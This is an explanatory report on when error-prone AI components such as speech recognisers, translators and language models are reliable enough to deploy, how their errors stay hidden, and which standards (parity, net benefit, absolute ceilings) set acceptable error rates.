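# When Imperfect AI Components Are Good Enough to Deploy, and How Their Errors Stay Hidden

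## What are imperfect components and hidden errors?

Many everyday products contain programs that are sometimes wrong. Speech recognisers transcribe words incorrectly, translation programs pick the wrong sense of a phrase, and language models, which generate text by predicting what should come next, produce grammatical sentences that are false. Companies and public bodies still use such programs in email, transport and medicine, and some of the resulting products work well. Whether a product is good enough depends partly on how often its parts go wrong, and partly on whether anything or anyone stops a mistake before it does harm.

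A component is a part of a product that does one job, such as a speech recogniser or a translator. The system is the components plus the software, checks and people that turn their outputs into a result someone uses. An error is an output that is wrong for how it is used, so the same sentence can be an error in a prescription and harmless in a diary. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* advises engineers to treat any machine-learned model as an unreliable component that will be wrong at unknown times for unknown reasons. It argues that engineers can plan for these mistakes even though they cannot predict them.

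### An invented example: the clinic

This report uses an invented clinic as a running example. A doctor dictates instructions for a new medicine to a patient who reads Spanish but not English. A speech recogniser transcribes her words, a language model shortens them into a note, and a translator puts the note into Spanish. The medicine comes in 5-milligram tablets. Doctors prescribe 15 milligrams a day for this patient's illness and 50 milligrams a day for a more serious one, so either dose looks plausible.

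| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| The doctor says | Take fifteen milligrams once a day, that's three tablets, in the morning with food, and come back in three weeks. |
| The recogniser writes | take fifty milligrams once a day that's three tablets in the morning with food and come back in three weeks |
| The language model shortens this to | Take 50 mg every morning with food. Come back in 3 weeks. |
| The translator writes | Tome 50 mg cada mañana con comida. Vuelva en 3 semanas. |

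The recogniser got one word wrong out of twenty. The language model produced a fair summary of the text it received, and the Spanish translates the summary correctly. A patient who follows the note will take ten tablets a day instead of three.

The summary did some damage of its own, though most people would call it a good one. The transcript still contained a contradiction, because three 5-milligram tablets do not make 50 milligrams, and an attentive reader could have spotted it. The language model dropped the tablet count as redundant, and the last clue in the text went with it. (How error rates combine over several steps is a matter of arithmetic, which a later section works through.)

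### Why a system can be better or worse than its parts

*Planning for Mistakes* uses a driverless light railway as a running example. Its obstacle detector, a model that interprets camera images, will sometimes miss something on the track. A fence along the line keeps most obstacles away. Doors at the platform edge open only when a train is standing there, and pressure sensors stop the train's own doors from trapping a passenger when the vision model fails. These safeguards reduce the number of model errors that can hurt somebody, so the railway as a whole can be safer than its detector, even though the model is no more accurate. Similarly, a few lines of ordinary software that compared the dose with the tablet count would have stopped the clinic's note.

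Combining components can also make things worse. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated repair procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing to the machine. An engineer who checked the search program, the language model and the technician separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

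*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports a real incident of this kind. A company ran a question-answering system in which a search component found documents and a language model wrote answers from them. The search component converted every document and question into a list of numbers, then picked the documents whose numbers were closest to the question's. One day a scheduled job converted the documents again with a newer model, while questions still went through the old one, so the two sets of numbers could no longer be meaningfully compared. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search component still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material. The problem lasted nine days, until a user complained.

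### Error rate and severity

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, for a stated kind of input and a stated definition of error. In another example from *Planning for Mistakes*, an obstacle detector with an average accuracy of 99.99 per cent could still fail on every wheelchair user. That average allows one error in 10,000 cases, and those errors may all involve wheelchair users. Software tends to fail repeatedly on particular inputs, whereas a steel axle breaks more or less at random.

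The definition of error can mislead just as badly. Engineers usually score speech recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in an accurate transcript. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to compare accurate transcripts of 298 patient utterances with commercial recognisers' output. The clinicians judged whether each difference would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition.

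One patient, who was short of breath, was asked about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient said "Not throat", which the recogniser transcribed as "not so". The clinicians rated the clinical impact as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a closing throat. Its word error rate was 12 per cent. Another patient's "been feeling fine actually" became "it's sitting fine actually", which changed nothing medically important but gave a word error rate of 33 per cent. Each transcript contains two word errors, but the first reply was seventeen words long and the second, without its "uh", only six. The clinic's wrong dose would have given a lower word error rate than either, at 5 per cent.

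Across the whole sample, word error rate was only weakly related to clinical impact, with a rank correlation of about 0.21 (0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement). This shows that counting wrong words is a poor way to measure harm. The sample is small and covers only patients' speech, so it can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in dictated doses.

Severity is the name for that harm: how much damage an error does if nobody catches it. It is harder to measure than a word count. The two clinicians gave the same rating in only 79 per cent of cases before they sat down to settle their differences. Pan and colleagues combine frequency and severity in a simple approximation:

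risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

A violation here is an output or action that breaks a safety requirement. If one clinic note in ten has a clumsy phrase and one in a thousand has a wrong dose, someone who only counted errors would find a hundred clumsy phrases for each wrong dose and would probably work on style. Testing can also underestimate the average severity in the formula. Pan and colleagues expect most failures of AI agents, which are systems that take actions through other software, to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. A test of a few hundred cases may include none of the catastrophic failures, which would make the estimate far too low.

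### What a claim of reliability needs

Reliability is how dependably a system does its job under stated operating conditions. It includes the error rate, but also how consistently the system succeeds and how badly it fails. Paul and Nandy cite a scheme for AI agents that splits reliability into twelve measures. The idea comes from older engineering. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition from an international standard that applies to any item. The standard defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

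Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. "Our recogniser is 95 per cent accurate" is therefore not yet such a claim.

The definition of failure has to cover more than wrong answers. Pan and colleagues include privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools, and they even count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. That last criterion is debatable for a translation system, whose users care only about the translation. It makes more sense for a system that will later face slightly different problems, where the same invalid reasoning may produce a wrong answer.

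Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the claim is meant to hold. A recogniser that works well for one doctor in a quiet office may do much worse with another doctor in a corridor. Evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it is valid only while the conditions stay materially the same. If the clinic installs a new version of its language model, it has to test the affected parts again, even if the new version is better on average.

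A testable claim for the clinic might be that no more than a stated share of Spanish notes give the wrong drug, dose or timing when the clinic's own doctors dictate in English in the consulting room, using the current versions of all three components. To test this, a bilingual checker would compare several thousand notes with the recordings.

Pan and colleagues work through a real case, using data from driverless cars on Californian public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They define failure as a disengagement, when the car leaves autonomous mode, and use the disengagement and mileage reports that the state required from companies. Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but per thousand miles Waymo had 0.08 and Zoox 0.59. Of the four companies in the data, Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. The definition of failure still limits what anyone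 can conclude, because it leaves out cars that behave dangerously while nobody takes over.

### Hidden errors

A hidden error is one that someone acts on, or that stays in the system, because nobody responsible for it has noticed it. If the clinic's recogniser had crashed or the language model had refused the task, the doctor would have had no note and would have written one herself. That visible failure would have delayed her by a few minutes. The note with the wrong dose causes no trouble when it appears, and it looks exactly like a correct one. This is a good reason to accept another of Pan and colleagues' definitions, which counts a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and abstains, by declining or by passing the case to a person.

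In the 150 incident reports that Paul and Nandy collected, silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, while crashes took 12 minutes. The exact figures may be unreliable because about a third of the reports came from a small number of companies and the rest from open-source projects. One of the paper's examples also cannot have happened as described, because it attributes lost results to a difference between 0.85 and 0.85000000000000001, which standard computer arithmetic stores as the same number. Still, crashes are very likely much easier to notice than silent failures.

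Language models can turn a visible failure into a hidden one. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that he built and ran. A logging fault saved a web error page where the system normally kept news material. The language model then used the error text to write an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant delivered it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" behaviour.

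He documented 22 incidents over eight weeks. They stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70 per cent of the silent failures. That share partly reflects how he chose the cases. He included only incidents that the automated checks had missed for some time, which leaves out problems the checks caught at once and any that nobody has found yet.

Whether an error stays hidden depends on who could have noticed it and what they could compare it with. The clinic's patient has a Spanish note and a box of tablets, but doesn't know the usual dose. Real patients do sometimes catch mistakes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) grew out of patients' complaints about errors in their records from AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Digital Trends' *UK health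 advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes one case in which a scribe recorded demyelination, a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, when the scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning that there was none. A patient may notice that her record lists a disease she does not have, but she is much less likely to notice an error in an unfamiliar dose. Complaints therefore reveal only the errors that patients were able to recognise.

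The doctor, as reviewer, is better placed because she knows what she meant to say. But she would have to read the English summary closely, and she can't check the Spanish unless she knows the language. In Ontario, officials point out that doctors must review the notes their AI scribes produce, and that no patient harm has been reported among the roughly 5,000 physicians who use them, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, since someone would have to notice the harm and trace it to a note before reporting it. The province's auditor general used simulated consultations, so the testers knew what the notes should contain. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine fabricated information. Those figures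 count products, not notes, so they don't give an error rate per note.

The developer usually learns about errors through other people's reactions. Abridge, an American maker of AI scribes, monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after it releases a model, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). These signals are useful when a clinician spots a mistake, but a clinician who overlooks a wrong dose makes no edit and writes no comment, so the developer cannot tell that note from one without errors.

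## Which uses can tolerate errors?

The clinic's three components are a bad choice for prescriptions, but the same chain could translate a spoken parking announcement into Spanish, where a wrong word would delay a visitor by a few minutes. Church and Hovy (1993), in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation*, argued that developers should choose a use before they debate quality. They had surveyed the literature on evaluating translation programs and found no measure that suited every use. They thought the way to test a program often becomes fairly clear once someone has chosen a suitable use for it.

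One of their examples compares two translation programs that both seemed roughly 80 per cent successful. Meteo translated weather forecasts, and Metal attempted unrestricted text. Metal's figure, which ranged from 45 to 85 per cent, was the share of its translations that were correct. Meteo's was the share of its input that it handled alone, because it also tried to identify the translations that a professional should check. The percentages don't show that Meteo was a fairly complete solution to a small problem, while Metal was a partial solution to a much larger one.

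### The ALPAC report and the trouble with post-editing

Machine translation had already lost its funding once by the time Church and Hovy wrote. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University gave a widely publicised demonstration on a small text they had examined in advance, which raised hopes that later programs could not meet. Ten years later the US government asked a committee of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), for advice. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human help, and that nobody was likely to do so soon. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) says the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years.

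ALPAC wanted translation quality to be "adequate to the needs of the requester", and thought it wasteful to polish a translation for a handful of readers. Machine translation compared badly mainly because human translation was a good alternative. The US Air Force's machine translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, according to an appendix from the National Academies, while its staff translators cost about $40 and its contractors about $33. The machine figure left out overheads and equipment, while the contractors' price included their overheads. Human translators were also plentiful. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

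Much of the machines' cost came from post-editing, in which a person corrects the program's output. Church and Hovy rejected extensive post-editing, which aims for a text as good as a professional's own, because it can cost more than human translation. By their figures for Taum-Aviation, another translation program, the translation step cost 7.9 cents by machine and 10 cents by hand, but human revision cost 6.8 cents for the machine's text and only 3 cents for the translator's. Including preparation and proofreading, the total was 18.3 cents for machine translation and 14.5 cents for human translation.

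A Canadian government trial of a translation program called Weidner had a similar result. Human translation was almost twice as fast when the testers counted every step, and still slightly faster when they left out the machine's running time, some dictionary work and the typing. None of the participants wanted to keep using the program. One text contained a long list of crop varieties, and Weidner put a French article in front of most of the names. Each mistake was obvious and trivial, but a translator had to delete every article and fix every capital letter, and would probably have finished sooner by starting again.

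Church and Hovy preferred uses that asked less of the program:

- **A translator's workstation.** The computer starts with dictionaries, word processing and old translations, and takes on more of the work only as it proves reliable.
- **Rapid post-editing.** The European Commission offered its staff a quick, rough correction of machine output at four or five pages an hour. Customers could still order a full translation, and translators could decline the work.
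- **Raw output.** Scientists at two nuclear research centres read uncorrected translations from 1963 to 1973.
- **Glossing.** An email program prints English equivalents under the harder French words and leaves the grammar to the reader.

In a survey, 96 per cent of the nuclear scientists had recommended the translation service to colleagues or would do so, although they said that 21 per cent of the text was unintelligible and that it took almost twice as long to read as an English original. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that they understood what they read, because they could have misunderstood some passages without knowing it. ALPAC described a test of a different program in which readers of raw machine translations of physics texts scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension than readers of human translations.

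### What makes a use tolerant

Church and Hovy listed six features of a good application, including realistic expectations, economic sense and users who know what the program can't do. Some of the six are about marketing and research strategy. Whether a use can tolerate errors depends on a narrower set of conditions, and the examples above illustrate most of them.

Uses can tolerate errors better when the errors are easy to see. The glossing program would have translated *société* as "society" in a message where the word meant a company, but the French word stayed on the screen beside the mistake. The raw translations of the 1960s read so badly that they were obviously the work of a machine. A modern translation program makes far fewer errors, but its fluent writing makes the remaining ones harder to spot, so a better component can be less suitable in this respect.

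Errors should also be easy to correct, and the crop list shows that visible errors aren't always. The user should also be able to reverse whatever the system did. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a thermostat that picks the wrong temperature, which the resident can reset. A designer can sometimes make an action reversible. For example, a shop that chooses clothes for its customers and posts them automatically can offer free returns.

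A draft or a pointer to a source is safer than a final product because someone will consult another text before acting. A scientist who found a promising raw translation could order a proper one, but the clinic's note is the last thing the patient reads before she takes the tablets.

Finally, errors matter less when the alternative is nothing, or something worse. In the same survey of nuclear scientists, 87 per cent preferred machine translation if a human translation would take three times as long. But the alternative is easy to misjudge. A Spanish note with occasional errors may be worse for the clinic's patient than an English note she can't read, because she would probably ask somebody what the English note says but would follow a clear Spanish one, including any errors.

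### A cost rule

These conditions can be combined into a rough calculation. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 5 per cent, which gives 50 errors. Somebody pays to check the outputs. Each error that the check catches costs something to repair, and each one it misses does some harm. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives the cost per output, and the system is worth using if its value per output is higher:

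value gained > cost of checking + (error rate × share caught × cost of repair) + (error rate × share missed × harm per missed error)

A system adds value only by improving on the best alternative, so one that replaces a good, cheap service has little room for errors.

With no checking, the first two costs disappear and the share missed is 100 per cent. If each error does £2 of harm, a 5 per cent error rate gives an expected cost of 10 pence per output, which almost any saving of time would justify. If each error does £10,000 of harm, the same component with the same error rate has an expected cost of £500 per output.

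Now suppose that a check costs £1 per output and catches 80 per cent of the errors, and that each repair costs £3.

| Harm per missed error | Cost per output without checking | Cost per output with checking |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | £0.10 | £1.14 |
| £10,000 | £500.00 | £101.12 |

In the low-harm case, the check costs ten times as much as the errors it is meant to prevent. In the high-harm case, it saves nearly £400 per output, but each output must still be worth more than £101 to justify using the system, and few translated notes are worth that much. If each note saved the clinic £5, a £1 check could miss at most about one error in 130 for the system to be worth using.

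*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) proves a simpler version of the rule for a reader who can ignore a research paper, trust it or check it. Checking is at least as good as trusting only if the chance of an error times the damage it would do is at least the cost of the check. By that reasoning, a perfect check on the system above would be worth at most 10 pence per output in the first case and £500 in the second. The reader must also compare checking with ignoring the paper. If checking costs too much, the reader should never do it, and should either trust the paper or ignore it.

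The cost of checking depends heavily on how much output somebody has to read. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four language models on six kinds of financial paperwork and scored 5,093 items of output. When a tool gave only answers, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any of them. When the instructions also required a source passage and a stated confidence for each answer, about 5 per cent of the answers were still wrong, but a reviewer could concentrate on the least confident 49 per cent. In 17 of 20 set-ups, this kept the remaining errors to at most 1 per cent of all items. An error rate of 1 per cent costs 2 pence per output if each error costs £2, and £100 if each error costs £10,000.

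Ahuja calculated these shares from the tools' outputs, without observing any reviewers, so they hold only if reviewers catch every error they are shown (a later section covers how well people actually do). The documents for four of the six tasks were also synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The approach also works only if a model's stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the models summarised long documents, which is close to what the clinic's language model does, their confidence did this barely better than chance.

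### Where the rule fails

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. But the clinic saves the price of an interpreter, while the patient suffers the overdose. If the clinic counts only its own gains and losses, it may correctly conclude that the system saves it money.

The same thing can happen inside an organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI system 65 per cent. Suppose she is so bad at checking that it isn't worth her effort, and doing the task herself costs her 2 units. Her net benefit is 2.5 units if she does the task and 3.1 if she hands it over unchecked, so she hands it over. Her employer's benefit falls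 from 6.9 units to 4.9, because the employer loses more from a failure than she does and bears only part of the cost of her effort. In this model, she makes that choice because she applies the cost rule to her own costs, not because she is lazy or biased.

The rule also assumes that money can make up for harm. That is reasonable for a delivery firm that makes thousands of small mistakes and pays for each one out of revenue, but much less so for a permanent injury, which no number of convenient notes can undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent could still have a good average. The paper instead treats safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere cannot offset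 any decline in it, though this leaves open who sets the limit.

Some harms are so rare that no one can estimate their probability for the formula. An error that does £10 million of harm adds an average of £10 to the cost of each output if it happens once in a million outputs, and £100 if it happens once in 100,000. A trial of 1,000 outputs would probably contain no such error at either rate, so it couldn't show the developer which figure to use. *The Verification Tax* (2026) argues that this kind of difficulty grows as models improve. It concerns audits that check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the audit has to become more precise in proportion as the error rate falls, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the error rate, so cutting errors to a tenth means the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many examples.

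### Assistants and unattended systems

Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system if its failures are unpredictable. An invented example shows how this follows from the cost rule. An employee needs ten minutes to answer a customer's letter, or 1,000 minutes for a hundred letters. A program drafts all hundred answers and gets 90 right. If she can check a draft in two minutes and rewrites the ten bad ones from scratch, she spends 200 minutes checking and 100 rewriting, and saves 700. If the program sends its answers unchecked, she saves all 1,000 minutes, but ten customers get a wrong answer.

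She saves time only if checking a draft is much quicker than writing one. If she needed nine minutes to check each draft, she would spend 900 minutes checking and 100 rewriting, and save no time. Extensive post-editing failed in much the same way. Ahuja distinguishes tasks such as copying a fee out of a contract, where a reviewer can confirm the answer quickly, from tasks that call for judgement, where checking an answer takes nearly as much work as reaching one.

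Predictable failures would make unattended use easier. If the ten bad answers were always about refunds, the company could send refund letters to a person and automate the rest. Rabanser and colleagues found little such predictability. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. In simulated customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. That test used only 26 tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in real customer service.

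Some designs fall between a draft and full automation. *Planning for Mistakes* distinguishes systems that act by themselves, systems that prompt a person for a decision, and systems that only organise or annotate information. Prompts suit tasks where mistakes are serious, provided the prompts are infrequent, because people who see too many start to click them away. Annotation can work even when mistakes are common, since the user is free to ignore it. A system can also switch between these modes. The driverless train, for example, could run by itself most of the time and call a remote operator if an obstacle stayed on the track for more than twenty seconds.

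### How organisations choose

Many organisations seem to choose uses that can tolerate errors, or to limit what the system can do so that errors matter less. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents and analysed survey answers about 86 systems in live or pilot use. About 68 per cent of these systems took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Just over half mainly served the organisation's own employees. Teams said in interviews that they released agents internally first because mistakes there did less damage and experts were nearby.

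Interviewees also described how teams keep errors reversible. One agent investigates faults in live services and writes bug reports, but has no permission to change anything. Other agents can make changes, but only in an isolated copy of the system, where automatic rules check the result before it goes live. In other cases, the agent suggests an action and an engineer carries it out. Speed was rarely a reason to leave people out of the process, since 66 per cent of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

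The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts and leaves out abandoned projects, so it can't show that these precautions make a deployment succeed. The data end in November 2025, and teams may have allowed their agents more steps since then. Most teams could not have filled in the first term of the cost rule, because only 39 per cent had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job. In addition, 26 per cent said no meaningful comparison existed.

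Some of these uses also fail the condition that errors should be easy to see, even with a person involved. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and identifies risks, always in that order. The team often learns that the agent was wrong only after money has been lost or a patient's approval has been delayed.

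## How low must the error rate be, and who decides?

Before the cost rule can show whether a system is worth using, someone has to choose what the system must beat and whose losses count. Researchers, engineers and lawmakers have made that choice in four main ways, and the clinic could apply any of them to its Spanish notes.

| Standard | What it would require of the clinic's notes |
|---|---|
| Parity | The notes are as good as a human interpreter's |
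| Net benefit | Fewer patients come to harm with the system than without it |
| Absolute ceiling | No more than, say, one note in a million gives a wrong dose |
| Law | Accuracy is appropriate to the purpose, and the maker declares it |

A system can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose interpreters wrote a wrong dose in one note in 1,000, and the clinic's system in one note in 2,000. The system would outperform the interpreters and halve the harm, but its error rate would be 500 times the ceiling.

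### Parity with people

In 2018 a Microsoft team claimed that its program translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, rated single sentences from 0 to 100 for how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. The best version of the program averaged 69.0 and the professionals 68.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

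The team did not claim that the program made no mistakes, or that the result would hold for other languages and subjects. But even its narrow claim of parity depended on which human translations it used for comparison. The same crowd workers also scored an older set, the official reference translations published by the annual machine translation conference WMT. That set contained known errors and averaged only 62.1. The program that had won the conference's contest the year before averaged 62.3, so the researchers could have declared parity for that program too if they had used the older set as the benchmark.

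The definition also makes parity easier to reach with a weak test. A test may show no difference either because the translations are equally good or because the judges cannot see how they differ. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected the second. They asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations from Microsoft's published data, for either single sentences or whole articles.

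When the translators judged meaning sentence by sentence, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 comparisons that did not end in a tie, which shows no clear preference. When they judged whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, which is unlikely to be chance. One article was about an app whose name the human translator always gave as "WeChat Move the Car". The program translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Someone who saw only one of those sentences might accept the name, but a reader of the whole article would wonder whether the names referred to the same app.

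The study was small and covered only one language pair, and the translators often disagreed with each other. Still, when professionals judged single sentences, they found no more difference than Microsoft's crowd workers had, so the longer text explains the result better than the judges' expertise does.

Machine translation has since improved enough that this objection is no longer decisive. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how professional annotators judged translations of whole documents, many of them chosen by the organisers for their difficulty. Human translations reached the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, beat the other programs in 14. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) traces the change through earlier WMT contests. In one set with detailed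 error marking, the human translation came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and for none of three in 2024.

Kim and colleagues also counted the human translators' errors. Annotators had marked at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of the human-translated segments (passages of a sentence or more), depending on the language pair. Some of these errors were matters of style, but others were not. In the three contests that counted wrong names separately, wrong names made up 3 to 15 per cent of the human translators' errors. A program can therefore match professional translators and still make many mistakes.

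Translation programs can also fail on sentences that any bilingual person would get right. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading programs mistranslate. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose the female one. Contributors could submit an input only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed on it, so the collection doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet such errors. It does show that translations of equal average quality can contain very different mistakes.

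The average doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does, and it may come from easier conditions than the user's. In the 2025 contest, the hardest material to translate was speech, which participants received as audio with an automatic transcript, probably because the transcripts contained errors. The clinic's system has the same problem. The doctor said "three tablets", which an interpreter in the consulting room would have heard, but the English summary gave the wrong dose. A judge who compared "Tome 50 mg" with that summary would give it full marks because it translates the summary accurately.

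Parity can also be too strict. A parking announcement doesn't need an interpreter's accuracy, and parity is the wrong comparison if nobody would have paid for an interpreter.

### Net benefit

The net-benefit standard compares the outcomes of using a system with those of not using it. Its best-known application is to self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND modelled 500 possible futures in *The Enemy of Good*, which RAND summarises in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). Waiting for nearly perfect cars did not save more lives over the long term in any of them.

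RAND illustrates the argument with two scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The cars improve as they cover more miles, and by 2035 they are about 90 per cent safer. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which don't go on sale until 2040. Buyers take them up faster because they are so safe, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

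The initial 10 per cent improvement contributes little to the larger figure. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so if every car had been 10 per cent safer, about 3,700 fewer people would have died. Over fifty years, that rate would save 185,000 lives, even if every car were replaced on the first day. Even allowing for more traffic, most of the 1.1 million must come from the later improvement. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether cars improve because they are sold early. If developers could learn as much from test fleets, simulations or a limited taxi service, waiting would cause fewer extra deaths than RAND's comparison suggests.

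Experience since then partly supports that objection. Waymo has run driverless taxis in a few American cities without selling cars to the public. In 2025 its own researchers reported that, over 56.7 million miles, these taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas. If that is right, a developer can get far beyond 10 per cent without a mass release. But it took years, during which most people kept driving themselves, and that is the delay RAND was worried about. The distance is also too short to show much about deaths. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even they would be expected to cause fewer than one over 56.7 million miles.

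Kalra raised another objection herself. She warned that one crash by a fairly safe car could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and that this might cost the most lives of all. She thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Her husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles when RAND published the report. RAND disclosed this, had the report peer reviewed, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced it.)

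The numbers help explain the backlash. If every American car drove itself and was 10 per cent safer than a human driver, about 33,000 people a year would still die, and most of their families could blame a manufacturer. The 3,700 people saved each year would not know who they were. Some of the dead would have survived if humans had been driving. Measured by total lives, the change is a clear gain, but a pedestrian who never chose to share the road with these cars may reasonably want a say in it.

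The average driver is also a questionable benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, careful driver who switched to a car 10 per cent safer than average could be in more danger. RAND acknowledged that in 2017 there was no accepted way to show that a car had reached any particular level of safety, so a regulator who adopted the 10 per cent rule could not have been sure when a car met it.

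### Absolute ceilings

Aviation engineers work to a fixed limit, regardless of the alternatives to flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note in their survey of safety engineering. FAA guidance applies this limit to each type of failure that could destroy an aircraft, not to all crashes combined.

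The number has a rather ordinary origin. Regulators began with the accident record of earlier airliners, which was about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems, which gave one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures of this kind, and divided the allowance equally among them:

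1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The absolute ceiling started as a comparison with the risk passengers already accepted. Another industry can't adopt the figure unchanged, because its accident record and number of possible failures would be different.

Factories, chemical plants and railways use another set of limits. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, and it defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level has one limit for protection that is needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shut-off valve, and another for functions that are needed more often or work all the time.

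| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time it is needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous functions) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

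The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours (8,760). A valve that operates once a year and fails one time in 10,000 fails dangerously about once per 100 million hours.

Writers on AI often omit or confuse these units. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a probability below 1 in 100,000, without saying whether they mean per use or per hour. In the standard, any probability below 1 in 10,000 qualifies for rarely used functions, and 1 in 100,000 is the strict end of the range. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the usual requirement for critical computer systems at less than one failure in a billion "demands", or occasions when the system has to act, whereas aviation's requirement is per billion flight hours. A flight controller that made 50 decisions a second and failed once per billion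 decisions would fail about every 5,600 hours.

The mistake would be just as large for a language model. A service that answers 1,000 requests an hour and makes a dangerous error in one answer per 100,000 will make one every 100 hours. The SIL 4 limit for a function in constant use is one per 100 million hours, so the service would be a million times too unreliable, though its developer might say that it met SIL 4 by citing its error rate per answer.

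A more basic problem with quoting these figures for AI is that they were never measured error rates for software. Aviation guidance requires a stricter development process for software whose failure would be more dangerous, rather than assigning it a failure probability as it would for a pump or a valve. IEC 61508 also deals with design faults mainly through required methods, and its numerical limits are chiefly for hardware that fails at random.

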